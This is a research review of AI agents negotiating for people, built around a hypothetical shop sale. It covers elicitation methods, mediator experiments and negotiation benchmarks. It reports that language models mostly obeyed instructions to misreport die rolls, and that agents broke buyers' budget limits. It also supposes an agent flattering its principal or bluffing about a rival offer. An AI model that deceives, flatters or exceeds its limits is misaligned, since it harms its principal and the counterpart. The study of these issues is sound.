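This gives Ana a reason to care about goodwill if the buyer is going to be her landlord. But her agent still can't tell how much goodwill a price concession would create, and the MIT results suggest it might be very little. Students who earned more points felt hardly any better about the relationship (a correlation of 0.05), whereas those who thought their counterpart had listened and been fair usually felt much better about it. A visible favour may affect goodwill differently from a few extra points, but Ana's agent should probably try listening to the buyer before offering a €3,000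 concession.

The weak link between terms and feelings also makes satisfaction a risky target for an agent. If Ana judges her agent by how pleased she is, it could raise its score by describing a mediocre deal well. Helping her get better terms can also lower its score. *What do people value when they negotiate?* cites experiments in which people who focused on ambitious targets got better terms but were less satisfied with them. If Ana's agent tells her at the start that the buyer might pay €104,000, she may end up with more money but be less satisfied with the deal.

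### Shares people resent

Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, estimated how much people care about what the other side gets. Participants judged how satisfied they would be with various outcomes of a dispute, each of which gave one amount to them and another to the other person. Their satisfaction depended on their own payoff and on the gap between the two payoffs. It dropped steeply when the other person got more and slightly when the participant got more. In both cases, each further increase in the gap mattered less.

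Like the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this shape would lead Ana's agent to seek either equal gains or the highest price, never a price in between, because once she is somewhat ahead, each further euro bothers her less than the one before. The agent would usually seek the highest price, since the typical person in these studies minded being ahead only a little.

How people felt about getting more than the other person depended strongly on whether the two were on good terms and whether the dispute was personal or about business, but how they felt about getting less did not. Ana's agent could perhaps ask her once how much she minds getting less than a buyer, but it would need to ask about each buyer before deciding how much more than that buyer she would want to get.

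In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything, so responders have to give up money to express dissatisfaction, unlike in a survey. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published an early experiment of this kind in 1982, and many others have followed. Most proposers offer 40–50% of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time.

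If the buyer keeps the staff, any price between 70 and about 77 beats Ana's other offer but gives her less than a fifth of the joint gain, so she might well turn it down. But unlike responders in the game, who know how much money there is to divide, Ana doesn't know the buyer's gain. If an agent estimated it and told her, she could feel insulted by an offer she would otherwise have been happy with.

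### How the offer came about

A responder who rejects a low offer may dislike the split, or may resent the proposer for choosing it. The economists Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher separated these reasons by giving the proposer only two options. One was always to keep 8 and give the responder 2, and the other varied between games.

| The proposer's alternative | Responders who rejected the 8–2 split |
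|---|---|
| Keep 5, give 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, give 8 | 27% |
| None, since the alternative was also 8–2 | 18% |
| Keep 10, give 0 | 9% |

The offer was identical in every row, so no utility function based only on the two payoffs can explain the differences in rejection rates. Some people rejected the split even when the proposer had no choice, which suggests that they objected to the shares themselves. Many more rejected it when the proposer could have offered an equal split instead.

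Ana might similarly accept 77 from a buyer whose bank won't lend any more and refuse it from one with cash to spare. If her agent reports only the price, she won't know why the buyer stopped at 77, which she would have used to judge the offer. The agent would need to find out the reason, and the buyer has an obvious motive to blame the bank.

Psychologists distinguish distributive justice (fairness in who gets what) from procedural justice (fairness in how people reach the decision). The MIT students rated both. Procedural justice correlated most strongly with feelings about the process (0.67) and distributive justice with feelings about the outcome (0.62), but each also correlated above 0.5 with the other kind of feeling. People who thought the process was fair therefore tended to be happier with what they got. The correlations can't show whether good treatment makes a split look fairer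 or a good split improves people's memory of how the other side treated them.

Lipp describes an online experiment in which 212 people negotiated by exchanging only offers. A more aggressive counteroffer lowered subjective value for both negotiators, including the one who made it. So an agent that exchanges only numbers with the buyer can still leave a bad impression.

Two negotiators can also reach equally good terms but leave their counterparts with different feelings. *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, 2026) found that people liked female negotiating partners more than male ones, and so were more satisfied and more eager to negotiate with the same partner again, even when the negotiation was anonymous. The women's economic results were on par with the men's. Something in how the women negotiated must have come across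 without a name or a face. An agent's manner could presumably come across too, but these negotiators all spoke for themselves, so we can't tell from these results whether the buyer would credit Ana for her agent's courtesy.

### When people bargain only over price

Human negotiators often bargain only over price, even when no one tells them to. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. A negotiator who makes this "fixed-pie assumption", believing that one side can gain only if the other loses, has no reason to ask which issues matter most to the other side.

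Ana could make two mistakes as a result. She might assume that keeping the staff would make the deal worth 15 less to the buyer, the same amount it adds for her, when the buyer would really lose only 6. She would then see no point in proposing the swap that adds 9 to the joint gain. Thompson and Hastie call this a fixed-sum error. She might also make an incompatibility error by assuming that the buyer wants the staff gone when the buyer wants to keep them too. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so an agent that is good at finding swaps won't necessarily notice when both sides want the same thing.

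Most people who discovered a chance for joint gain did so within the first few minutes, and they earned more than people who discovered it later. *Judgment tasks and biases* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) draws the related conclusion that false beliefs need not hurt a novice negotiator who can correct them early. An agent should therefore probably ask about the buyer's priorities before the two sides exchange prices.

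When negotiators miss a shared interest, they can agree to something neither wanted. Suppose a different buyer would gain 5 from keeping Ana's experienced staff for a year. The buyer hides this because it thinks Ana would charge for the clause, and Ana hides her own wish for the same reason. They compromise on six months. If the benefits build up evenly over the year, Ana loses 7.5 and the buyer loses 2.5 compared with a full year, though both may believe they won a concession.

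*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on agreements in which both sides miss an outcome they both wanted. Sometimes people settled for less even after realising that their interests were compatible. The review is usually quoted as finding that about one agreement in five was lose-lose. eCampusOntario's *2.4 Negotiation* gives a much bleaker version, in which only 20% of the negotiations reached an integrative outcome, one that meets both sides' needs. The two figures measure different things, and the first is the one that fits Thompson and Hrebec's definition of a lose-lose agreement.

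Negotiators seem to miss compatible interests partly because they are taking part. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to spot these interests. High involvement made neutral observers more accurate but observers who favoured one side less accurate. This could be a reason to delegate to an agent with no stake in the outcome. But Ana's agent is supposed to be on her side, and telling it to fight hard for her might make it miss more compatible interests.

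Knowing the other person well doesn't reliably help negotiators find interests they share. Thompson and DeHarpport studied pairs of friends in *Relationships, goal incompatibility, and communal orientation relationships in negotiations*. The pairs most likely to make use of their joint interests saw the task as a problem to solve and were similar in communal orientation, which is roughly how much each person attends to the other's needs. Friends who differed in communal orientation were much less able to find compatible issues.

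### Preferences that come from a score sheet

Researchers can tell that negotiators have missed a gain only if they know what the negotiators want, so most experiments assign participants their preferences. In *Using Self-regulation to Successfully Overcome the Negotiation Disadvantage of Low Power*, participants played job candidates and received a table that gave one point for each extra €100 in wages, extra day of holiday or hour less of work. The points became tickets in a lottery for a €25 gift certificate. A participant who would give up €300 in real life to work an hour less would have lost two points by making that trade in the experiment.

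Such a table leaves out the hardest part of an agent's job, finding out what its principal wants. It also makes some reasonable behaviour look like a mistake. If someone gives up a few points to keep the conversation friendly, the researcher records a loss. The same doubt applies to *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, an analysis of 605 negotiations. Of those who had reached an inefficient deal, only 20.8% went on to a further stage in which they could try to improve it. The others may have overlooked an easy gain, or they may have been content with a deal that was worse only by the researchers' measure.

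How researchers present preferences can change the result. Curhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Conlon and Hunt that represented preferences with smiling and frowning faces instead of numbers. Participants became more emotionally involved, took longer and failed to agree more often. Point tables may therefore make bargaining look calmer than it is when people care about the outcome.

For these reasons, human results are an imperfect benchmark for agents. An agent that matches people's average score may still miss shared interests about as often as they do, and an agent that beats their score may do so by using up goodwill that the people were trying to protect.

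Much negotiation research, including the tests of the Subjective Value Inventory, also relies on students, who may want different things from other negotiators. In the lists Curhan and colleagues collected, students included quantifiable terms for 57% of the negotiations they described, compared with 44% for union and management negotiators and 36% for members of the public. The union and management negotiators mentioned trust for 16% of their negotiations, and the students for 5%. A designer who relied on student data could easily give trust too little weight in an agent for a firm that deals with the same suppliers every year.

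## Experiments in which people hand their preferences to software

Nobody can give Ana's agent a score sheet like the ones researchers can give students, so it has to find out what she wants through questions, rankings or conversation. Negotiation researchers call this elicitation, and they have tried it before talks, during them and after a deal.

### Weights fixed before the talks

Early negotiation software required people to quantify their preferences before bargaining. In the system that Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell tested in 1997, each side entered its preferences into a numerical utility model, which the program used to score tentative deals. After the sides agreed, the program could also suggest packages that made one side better off without harming the other. Howard Raiffa had proposed this step in 1985 as a "post-settlement settlement", in which the parties strike a deal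 in the usual way and then let a third party look for a better one, which replaces the original only if both accept it.

Few people benefited from the post-settlement phase in the studies that Yang and Nyarko (2026) review in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. In Rangaswamy and Shell's study, 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached this phase, but only six reopened the deal and three improved it. On Inspire, a web-based system widely used by negotiation researchers, 163 pairs reached an inefficient deal over bicycle parts. Fifty-two of them entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their deal, about one in eight of the 163.

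One reason was that the weights were out of date. Rangaswamy and Shell's participants reported that their preferences had shifted during the negotiation, so packages based on the old figures no longer appealed to them. Inspire did not let people revise their figures at the post-settlement stage. Suppose Ana enters €8,000 as the value of keeping the shop's name before the talks, then hears the buyer's plans for a new sign and realises that keeping the name is worth €12,000 to her. Keeping it costs the buyer €10,000. A program that still uses €8,000 will recommend dropping the name, even though both sides could now gain from keeping it.

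People also had to go back to their counterparts to get the improvement, and Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said this revived the uncomfortable part of bargaining. On Inspire, only about half of the pairs that entered the post-settlement phase exchanged two or more messages there.

### When another question is worth asking

An agent can keep its figures up to date by asking its principal questions during the negotiation, but each question uses up some of the principal's time and patience. It should therefore ask only when the answer could change what it does.

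Suppose Ana knows what the name is worth to her, but her agent knows only that the figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 12. The buyer will pay 87 without the name or 80 with it. If the agent can't ask Ana, it should keep the name, because the average value of 8 exceeds the 7 she gives up in price, for an expected gain of 1. Asking first raises the expected gain to about 1.56, because the agent then keeps the name only if her answer is above 7. Her answer is therefore worth about 0.56, or €560, and the agent should ask if the interruption would bother Ana less than losing that amount.

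Asking Ana about the staff could be much less useful. If the agent knows that keeping them is worth between 10 and 20 to her and costs the buyer 6, it should negotiate to keep them whatever she answers. Her exact figure would matter only if the price came close to the lowest she should accept.

Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out what to do when an agent can ask several questions in turn and isn't sure which deals the counterpart will accept. In their model, the value of proposing a deal is

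p × u + (1 − p) × a

where p is the chance that the counterpart accepts, u is the deal's utility to the user, and a is what the agent expects to get if the counterpart refuses and the talks go on. Before it asks, the agent knows only a range for u, so the value of proposing the deal, x, is uncertain too. For each deal it calculates an index z that solves

average of max(x − z, 0) = c

where c is the cost of asking about that deal. If the agent already had something worth z in hand, asking would just pay for itself. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index, provided that the index is above the best value it has already confirmed, and then repeats the comparison. Baarslag and Gerding took this rule from the economist Martin Weitzman's solution to a puzzle about which of several closed boxes to open, and showed that it is optimal under their assumptions.

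In one worked example, an agent is buying software for a user called Alice. Going without the software has a utility of 0.2, and each question the agent asks her reduces utility by 0.2. The agent may propose or accept only deals that it has asked her about.

| Deal | Alice's utility | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
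| Attractive | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The risky and safe deals have the same average utility, but the agent should ask about the risky one first because it might turn out to be excellent, and if it doesn't, the agent can still turn to the others. If Alice rates the risky deal above 0.325, the agent accepts it without asking anything else. Otherwise, it asks about the attractive deal and proposes it.

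Baarslag and Gerding simulated 200 negotiations, each with ten possible deals, and scored the results on a scale where the best conceivable deal is worth 1. Their rule for choosing what to ask the user beat simpler ones, such as asking about everything, when each question lowered the score by between 0.1 and 0.7. When each question lowered it by more than about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away.

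The simulated users always replied with an exact, reliable figure, and the agent could infer nothing about other deals from an answer about one. Baarslag and Gerding point out that if utility is additive, an agent would do better to ask about the weights of the issues. Their model does allow a different penalty for each question, so a designer could set a very high one for asking what Ana would take for her mother's diaries. But someone would have to know beforehand that the question would offend her. In 2020, an international tournament for negotiating agents made elicitation its challenge. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, each agent started with a partial ranking of the possible deals and incurred a penalty for every further query to its user.

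*When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes several obstacles that remain even when an agent has a good rule for asking questions. Someone has to list the issues before the agent can ask about them, and ordinary users aren't trained to do that. A list simple enough for them to understand may lead the agent to misjudge offers, so Baarslag and colleagues suggest keeping two models, a detailed one for the agent's calculations and a simpler one for talking to the user. Preferences also change over weeks or months, so an agent that renews a contract every year based on a single interview will end up acting on preferences the user no longer has.

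The way an agent words a question can also change the answer. People's preferences between outcomes can reverse depending on whether the outcomes look like gains or losses, and in a negotiation people often judge their own outcome against what the other side gets. If a deal keeps the staff and pays 87, Ana's agent could truthfully describe the price as 2 more than her other offer or as 17 less than the buyer could have paid. She might well accept the deal after the first description and refuse it after the second.

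Asking Ana for a fair deal doesn't settle much either, because people disagree about which principle of fairness applies. Baarslag and colleagues give the example of donated organs, which could be allocated by merit, equally or by need. The user also has to trust the agent enough to let it act, and that trust depends on understanding what the agent might do. But a counterpart who understood the agent equally well could exploit it, so Baarslag and colleagues recommend explaining the possible consequences to the user while keeping the agent's tactics hard for the other side to predict.

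### Preferences a person has not formed yet

All these methods assume that the user has an answer to give. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that users often lack the knowledge to form a preference. Using a classification from economics, they distinguish product features that people can easily judge, such as price, from those they can judge only after seeing examples and those they can judge only after an explanation. Ana can state her lowest price at once. She may not know whether she would mind a sign reading "formerly" and the old name until she sees a drawing of it. And she can't form a view on a clause that makes her liable for defects until someone tells her that she could be paying for repairs twenty years from now.

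Saracay and colleagues first tested the idea on 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, but the features they needed help with differed from person to person. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small, and it didn't test whether those preferences lasted or led to better purchases.

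They then built a benchmark in which language models recommended clothes, films and books to simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a target item but began with only a few of the preferences that would identify it. The shopper formed more preferences when the agent asked, showed or explained something in a way that suited the feature. After at most five turns of conversation, the agent recommended five items and the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had a shopper's full preferences from the start, but shoppers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time when it had to help them form those preferences. None of the five models tested got shoppers to form more than 54% of their preferences on average in any of the three product categories.

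The two larger models tended to stop talking too soon and concentrate on searching the catalogue. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. Stopping early can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 still had the best accuracy of the five on clothes, at 56%, although the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which typically used all five turns, did better on films (46% against 21%) and books (20% against 6%). The content of the turns also mattered. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. An agent may therefore learn more about Ana by showing her two draft contracts and pointing out what is unusual in each than by asking her another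 five questions.

Developers have since released stronger models, and buying a sweater isn't a negotiation. A deeper limitation is that every simulated shopper started with a hidden correct answer, so an agent could fail to bring out a preference but couldn't create a wrong one. Ana has no such answer. She may accept the liability clause if her agent calls it "standard" and refuse it if her agent calls it "open-ended", and either preference would then be her own. The benchmark can't measure whether an agent helps people form preferences or steers them.

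### A confidential interview after the deal

Yang and Nyarko tested Raiffa's post-settlement idea again in January 2026, with a language model in place of the numerical utility model. They recruited 344 adults in the United States through an online platform, paired them up and had them negotiate over a web domain by text chat. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, which depended on how good the final deal was for them, including its non-monetary terms. Yang and Nyarko told participants in the instructions that partners weren't competing for the bonus, so both could earn it.

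Control pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the other pairs, the procedure went on after the deal:

1. A model, GPT-4.1, interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had seen their deal and their chat, but not the confidential instructions for their roles. They could tell it as much as they liked.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, read both interviews and drafted a revised deal.
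3. Each side privately accepted or rejected the revision, which took effect only if both accepted.

Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 86.7%. Only one side accepted in nine pairs, and neither side accepted in one. The revision left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and lowered it in two.

The revisions changed the terms other than price. Only 9.6% of the control pairs' deals and 16% of the other pairs' original deals contained any such terms, and most of those restated the price or who would own the domain. All 75 revisions contained non-price terms. Seventy specified when the sale would close or how the buyer would pay, and 65 covered the practicalities and fees of transferring the domain. The participants had bargained almost entirely over price, even though their bonus did not depend only on price.

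People who had the interview were also happier. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale from the 319 participants who reached a deal and rated it.

| Statement | Control | With interview and revision |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
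| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant.

Yang and Nyarko argue that people can disclose more safely once they have settled the price. For example, a buyer might urgently need the domain for a product launch. A seller who learns this while the price is open can hold out for more. After the deal, the seller can't use the deadline to raise the price, because the buyer can keep the original agreement. The buyer can then mention the deadline and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, in which suppliers knew which location the buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so could drive the price down, but 94% of winning suppliers did so afterwards.

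This argument works best for terms that cost the other side little. Suppose Ana's price-only agent has sold the shop for 97.5 without the staff, so that she and the buyer each gain 12.5. A mediator then learns in confidence that keeping the staff is worth 15 to Ana and would cost the buyer 6. The mediator can't just add a clause to keep the staff, because at 97.5 the buyer would lose 6 and refuse. The price has to fall by between 6 and 15, so Ana again has a reason to hide her figure. If she says 15 and the mediator splits the difference, the price falls by 10.5, to 87. If she says 9, it falls by only 7.5, to 90.

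Some valuable swaps, such as dropping the name clause in return for keeping the staff, don't need a new price. But the experiment contains almost no cases in which one side gave up money for a term it cared about, so it gives little idea of how a mediator would handle such trades.

The revisions also may not have been as good as the acceptance rate suggests. Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance by both sides as a sign that a revision was better for at least one of them and worse for neither. But they had told these participants in advance that the system looked for "win-win improvements", and nobody had to carry out the terms they accepted. There was also no score for each term, so nobody can check how much a revision was worth.

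The higher satisfaction is even harder to interpret, because the control group had no comparable conversation after its deal. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention, or simply receiving an offer described as good for both sides, may explain part of the effect. To separate these causes from the effect of the new terms, the study could have used an active control, in which a model interviewed the control pairs for three minutes and then returned their own deal in tidier wording. If their satisfaction had risen as much, the new terms could not have been the reason.

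The interviews also show the risk of guessing what people want. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more often than anything else, but only 29 of the 105 people whose view was clear enough to classify plainly wanted it. The model may have raised the subject itself, because its instructions told it to suggest possible terms after inviting each person to talk. Only seven people mentioned assurances that the domain had a clean reputation and no technical problems, but all seven wanted them. Ana's agent might similarly keep offering her a plaque when she is worried about the lease.

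She would also have to believe that the interview was confidential. Yang and Nyarko call the mediator an "information fiduciary", a legal term for someone who must not use people's disclosures against them. Some legal scholars doubt that a profit-seeking platform can owe this loyalty to both its users and its shareholders. Others reply that fiduciaries have long served several parties at once.

### What people ask an agent to do

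Handing a decision to software can change the decision. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch report in two papers that people made fairer choices when they programmed an agent to act for them than when they dealt with the other person directly (*Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*; *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, 2018). By contrast, Baarslag and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may care less about fairness and ethics when they negotiate through another person.

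Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) reported a much less encouraging result in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Their participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

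| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the pattern among them was almost identical. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out how to get it.

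The 15% figure depends partly on the scoring, which counted anyone who set the dial even one notch below full accuracy as a cheat, though some of them may have seen that setting as a mild compromise. But the result held under different dial labels, and the training examples, which were easier to classify, shifted people's behavior in the same direction.

The fairness and dishonesty findings can both hold if how people give instructions matters more than whether they delegate. Someone who programs an agent may have to decide in advance how it should treat each possible offer, which prompts them to ask what would be fair. A dial or a one-line goal lets them skip that question. Ana's instruction to "get as much as you can" is such a goal. She might never write "tell the buyer that someone else has offered 100" when her other offer is 85, yet be content with an agent that makes that false claim.

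That explanation is incomplete, because even people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. The experiments also measured different things. Sharing money unfairly leaves another person with less, whereas misreporting a die roll costs only the researchers. These results do not show whether someone who programs an agent to divide money fairly would also tell it not to bluff.

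Most people now instruct agents in ordinary sentences, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for the die task. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to.

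The agents' responses differed far more. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though complying would have earned them more. Language models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Still, a human estate agent with scruples can protect Ana from an instruction she gave in a bad temper. If she wants software to do the same, she may have to tell it beforehand.

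Ana's standards may also change with experience. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that interacting with an artificial agent changed which negotiating tactics and norms people endorsed, often dramatically. She might forbid bluffing in her first negotiation but permit it in the next, after the other side's agent has bluffed her. An agent that stores her instructions would have to check whether she had thought the change through.

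Delegation can also affect how fairly the other side behaves. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants in Japan divide 100 points with either another person or an agent based on a GPT model, taking turns to make offers for up to three stages. Participants offered more to people than to the agent. In one version, the agent's earnings could affect another participant's pay. This didn't significantly raise what people offered the agent, but it made them more willing to accept its unfair offers. A buyer might therefore open with a lower offer to Ana's agent than to Ana, even if they know she gets the money.

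### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Two people who use the same model can still get different deals. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, studied people who wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated on their behalf. The agents had no information about who had instructed them, yet the users' gender and personality explained a substantial part of the results. Some of the differences were the reverse of those seen when people deal with each other in person. People also varied in what Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want.

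Whether such differences are welcome depends on their cause. An agent that settles for less because a generous seller told it to be generous has represented her well, but one that gets less because its seller wrote poor instructions has failed her. Both cases would appear in the data as a link between personality and price. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to know what each principal wanted, independently of what she wrote. Principals also sometimes write misleading instructions on purpose to toughen their agent's bargaining position, which makes the comparison harder.

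A principal who isn't confident in her instructions can keep more of the decisions for herself. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three ways of doing so with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours and wanted to raise the total worth of their chips. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

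- an adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore
- a coach commented on a move the player had drafted
- a delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it

Players could also decline the help on any turn. For another game, 44% said they would choose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Many of those who liked the adviser said it left them in control.

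The delegate seemed to produce the best results. Groups without AI achieved 54% of the largest possible joint gain, and groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more. Groups with the adviser or coach did little better than those without AI. Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's gain significant in their abstract, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for testing three kinds of help. The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomised one because the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment.

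Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, players revised only 30% of their offers and kept 96% of their decisions to accept or refuse. On their own, people tended to propose cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure may also have contributed, since players had 60 seconds for each turn and the model used about ten of them, leaving less time to consider its advice.

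The players' scores count a preference for even swaps as a loss, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that such offers may signal trustworthiness and help maintain cooperation, which would matter if the players were to meet again. The same edit can therefore be a mistake or a correction. If Ana's agent recommends dropping the shop's name and she puts it back, she may have misjudged how much the name matters to her, or the agent's formula may give it the wrong weight.

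Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent acts after a delay unless the user objects. Ana's sale takes weeks, so she could easily have a day to review each draft. Her objections would also give the agent information that the first interview missed, if it asks why she objected before changing a weight.

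## Simulated bargaining between language models over price and other terms

Suppose Ana's agent has interviewed her and knows that keeping the shop's staff is worth €15,000 to her and keeping its name is worth €8,000. The agent might still bargain as if only the price mattered. Researchers can check for this by having language models negotiate with each other. The researchers write both sides' preferences, so they can compare every deal with them.

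An agent can end up in price-only bargaining by at least three routes:

- Its objective names only the price.
- It anchors on the first number, so the final price depends mostly on the opening offer and barely moves when the other terms change.
- It concedes the other terms without getting anything for them.

Ana can fix a price-only objective by telling her agent about the staff, but the agent may still anchor on the buyer's opening offer. If the buyer opens at 90, an anchored agent may settle near 90 whether or not the staff stay, although Ana needs 15 more if they go. The agent may also give up the name as soon as the buyer objects. Dropping the name is efficient because it saves the buyer 10 and costs Ana only 8, but she should get at least 8 in return. If her agent asks for nothing, Ana loses 8, yet a researcher who looked only at the joint gain would record an improvement of 2.

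### Benchmarks that count only the price

Many tests of AI negotiators define success only in terms of money. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, in which a language model haggles over a single price with a simulated counterpart. A buyer's score is its reservation price minus the price it pays, a seller's is the price minus its reservation price, and no deal scores zero. To make negotiations comparable, the benchmark divides the score by the gap between the two reservation prices. Ana's agent would score 8% (2 out of 25) for selling at 87 with the staff kept and 50% for selling at 97.5 without them, although the deal at 87 is worth 4.5 more to her.

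Zhang and colleagues keep the scoring narrow so they can tell whether an agent misjudged the counterpart's hidden limit or knew it and still bargained badly. They set both that limit and the counterpart's rules of behaviour. Of the 13 models they tested, the leading ones nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they captured. The framework could include other terms, but this version does not.

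*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) uses a similar score for a longer task, in which agents run a simulated business for a year. Their negotiating score is the share of each price range that they keep, and across 18 models it ranged from 0.60 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7. The suppliers that conceded least made up 11% of the honest suppliers but received only 5% of the agents' spending. Buying less from them is sensible if only price matters, but a shop owner might value a supplier that never gives discounts and always delivers.

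In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that Yale researchers had "some of the clearest answers yet" about which AI system wins when two agents bargain. The article didn't name the models or the paper. Its description fits *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a Yale-led paper from April by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), which has the same number of negotiations and models. The five models in that paper, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all date from 2025, so the result doesn't show which of today's systems would win.

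Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, over the same 600 products. In 400 cases some price suited both sides, and in 200 none did. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, capturing 47% of the available gain as a buyer and 77% as a seller. The agents could attach a side offer to any price, and their instructions encouraged them to explore bonuses and bundles, but extras such as a free laptop bag did not change either side's score.

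Developers can use scores of this kind to train models as well as to rank them. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models, versions of Qwen3, to bargain in the same setting. Imitating good examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 recovered the lost deals but reduced that share somewhat. If a developer trained a commercial agent this way, the price-only objective would be built into the model, and Ana wouldn't find it by reading her prompt. The study did not test whether a model trained on price gives too little weight to other terms when its instructions mention them.

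*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) presents AgoraBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues describe as moving beyond profit by checking its measures against human preferences. This helps catch bargaining that most people would call bad, but it can't show whether an agent served the particular person it represents, whose wishes may differ from most people's.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from the payments company Visa, introduces the other, Bazaar. A language model plays a merchant that designs a product with three attributes and sets its price for each of 24 customers. Each customer buys the offer worth the most to them after subtracting the price. Attributes other than price do count here, but the preferences about them are the customers', while the agent works for the merchant and is scored on profit. Gemini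 3.1 Pro won 78% of the sales and Claude Opus 4.6 won 68%, but Opus 4.6 earned more because it charged more. Even the best of the 11 models made less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight.

Bazaar also tests how agents respond when customers' preferences change. Partway through, half of the customers swapped how much they valued two of the attributes, without the agents being told. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had learned the old preferences fastest, raising their share of sales by 46 and 40 percentage points, but they were among the worst at adjusting to the new ones, losing 19 points on average.

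### Agents that break a price limit

Even an agent that considers only price can get the price wrong. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu, Jiaxin Pei and colleagues reported budget violations and unreasonable deals by agents that bought and sold for consumers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent paid $900, which was below the normal price but $400 over budget. In retail negotiations, buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable.

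Bergemann and colleagues found that agents rarely violated their limits when a good deal existed. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller agreed to sell below its limit in 2.3% of negotiations overall and in 11.5% of those with o3 as the buyer. A model's average violation rate may therefore understate the risk when its counterpart bargains hard.

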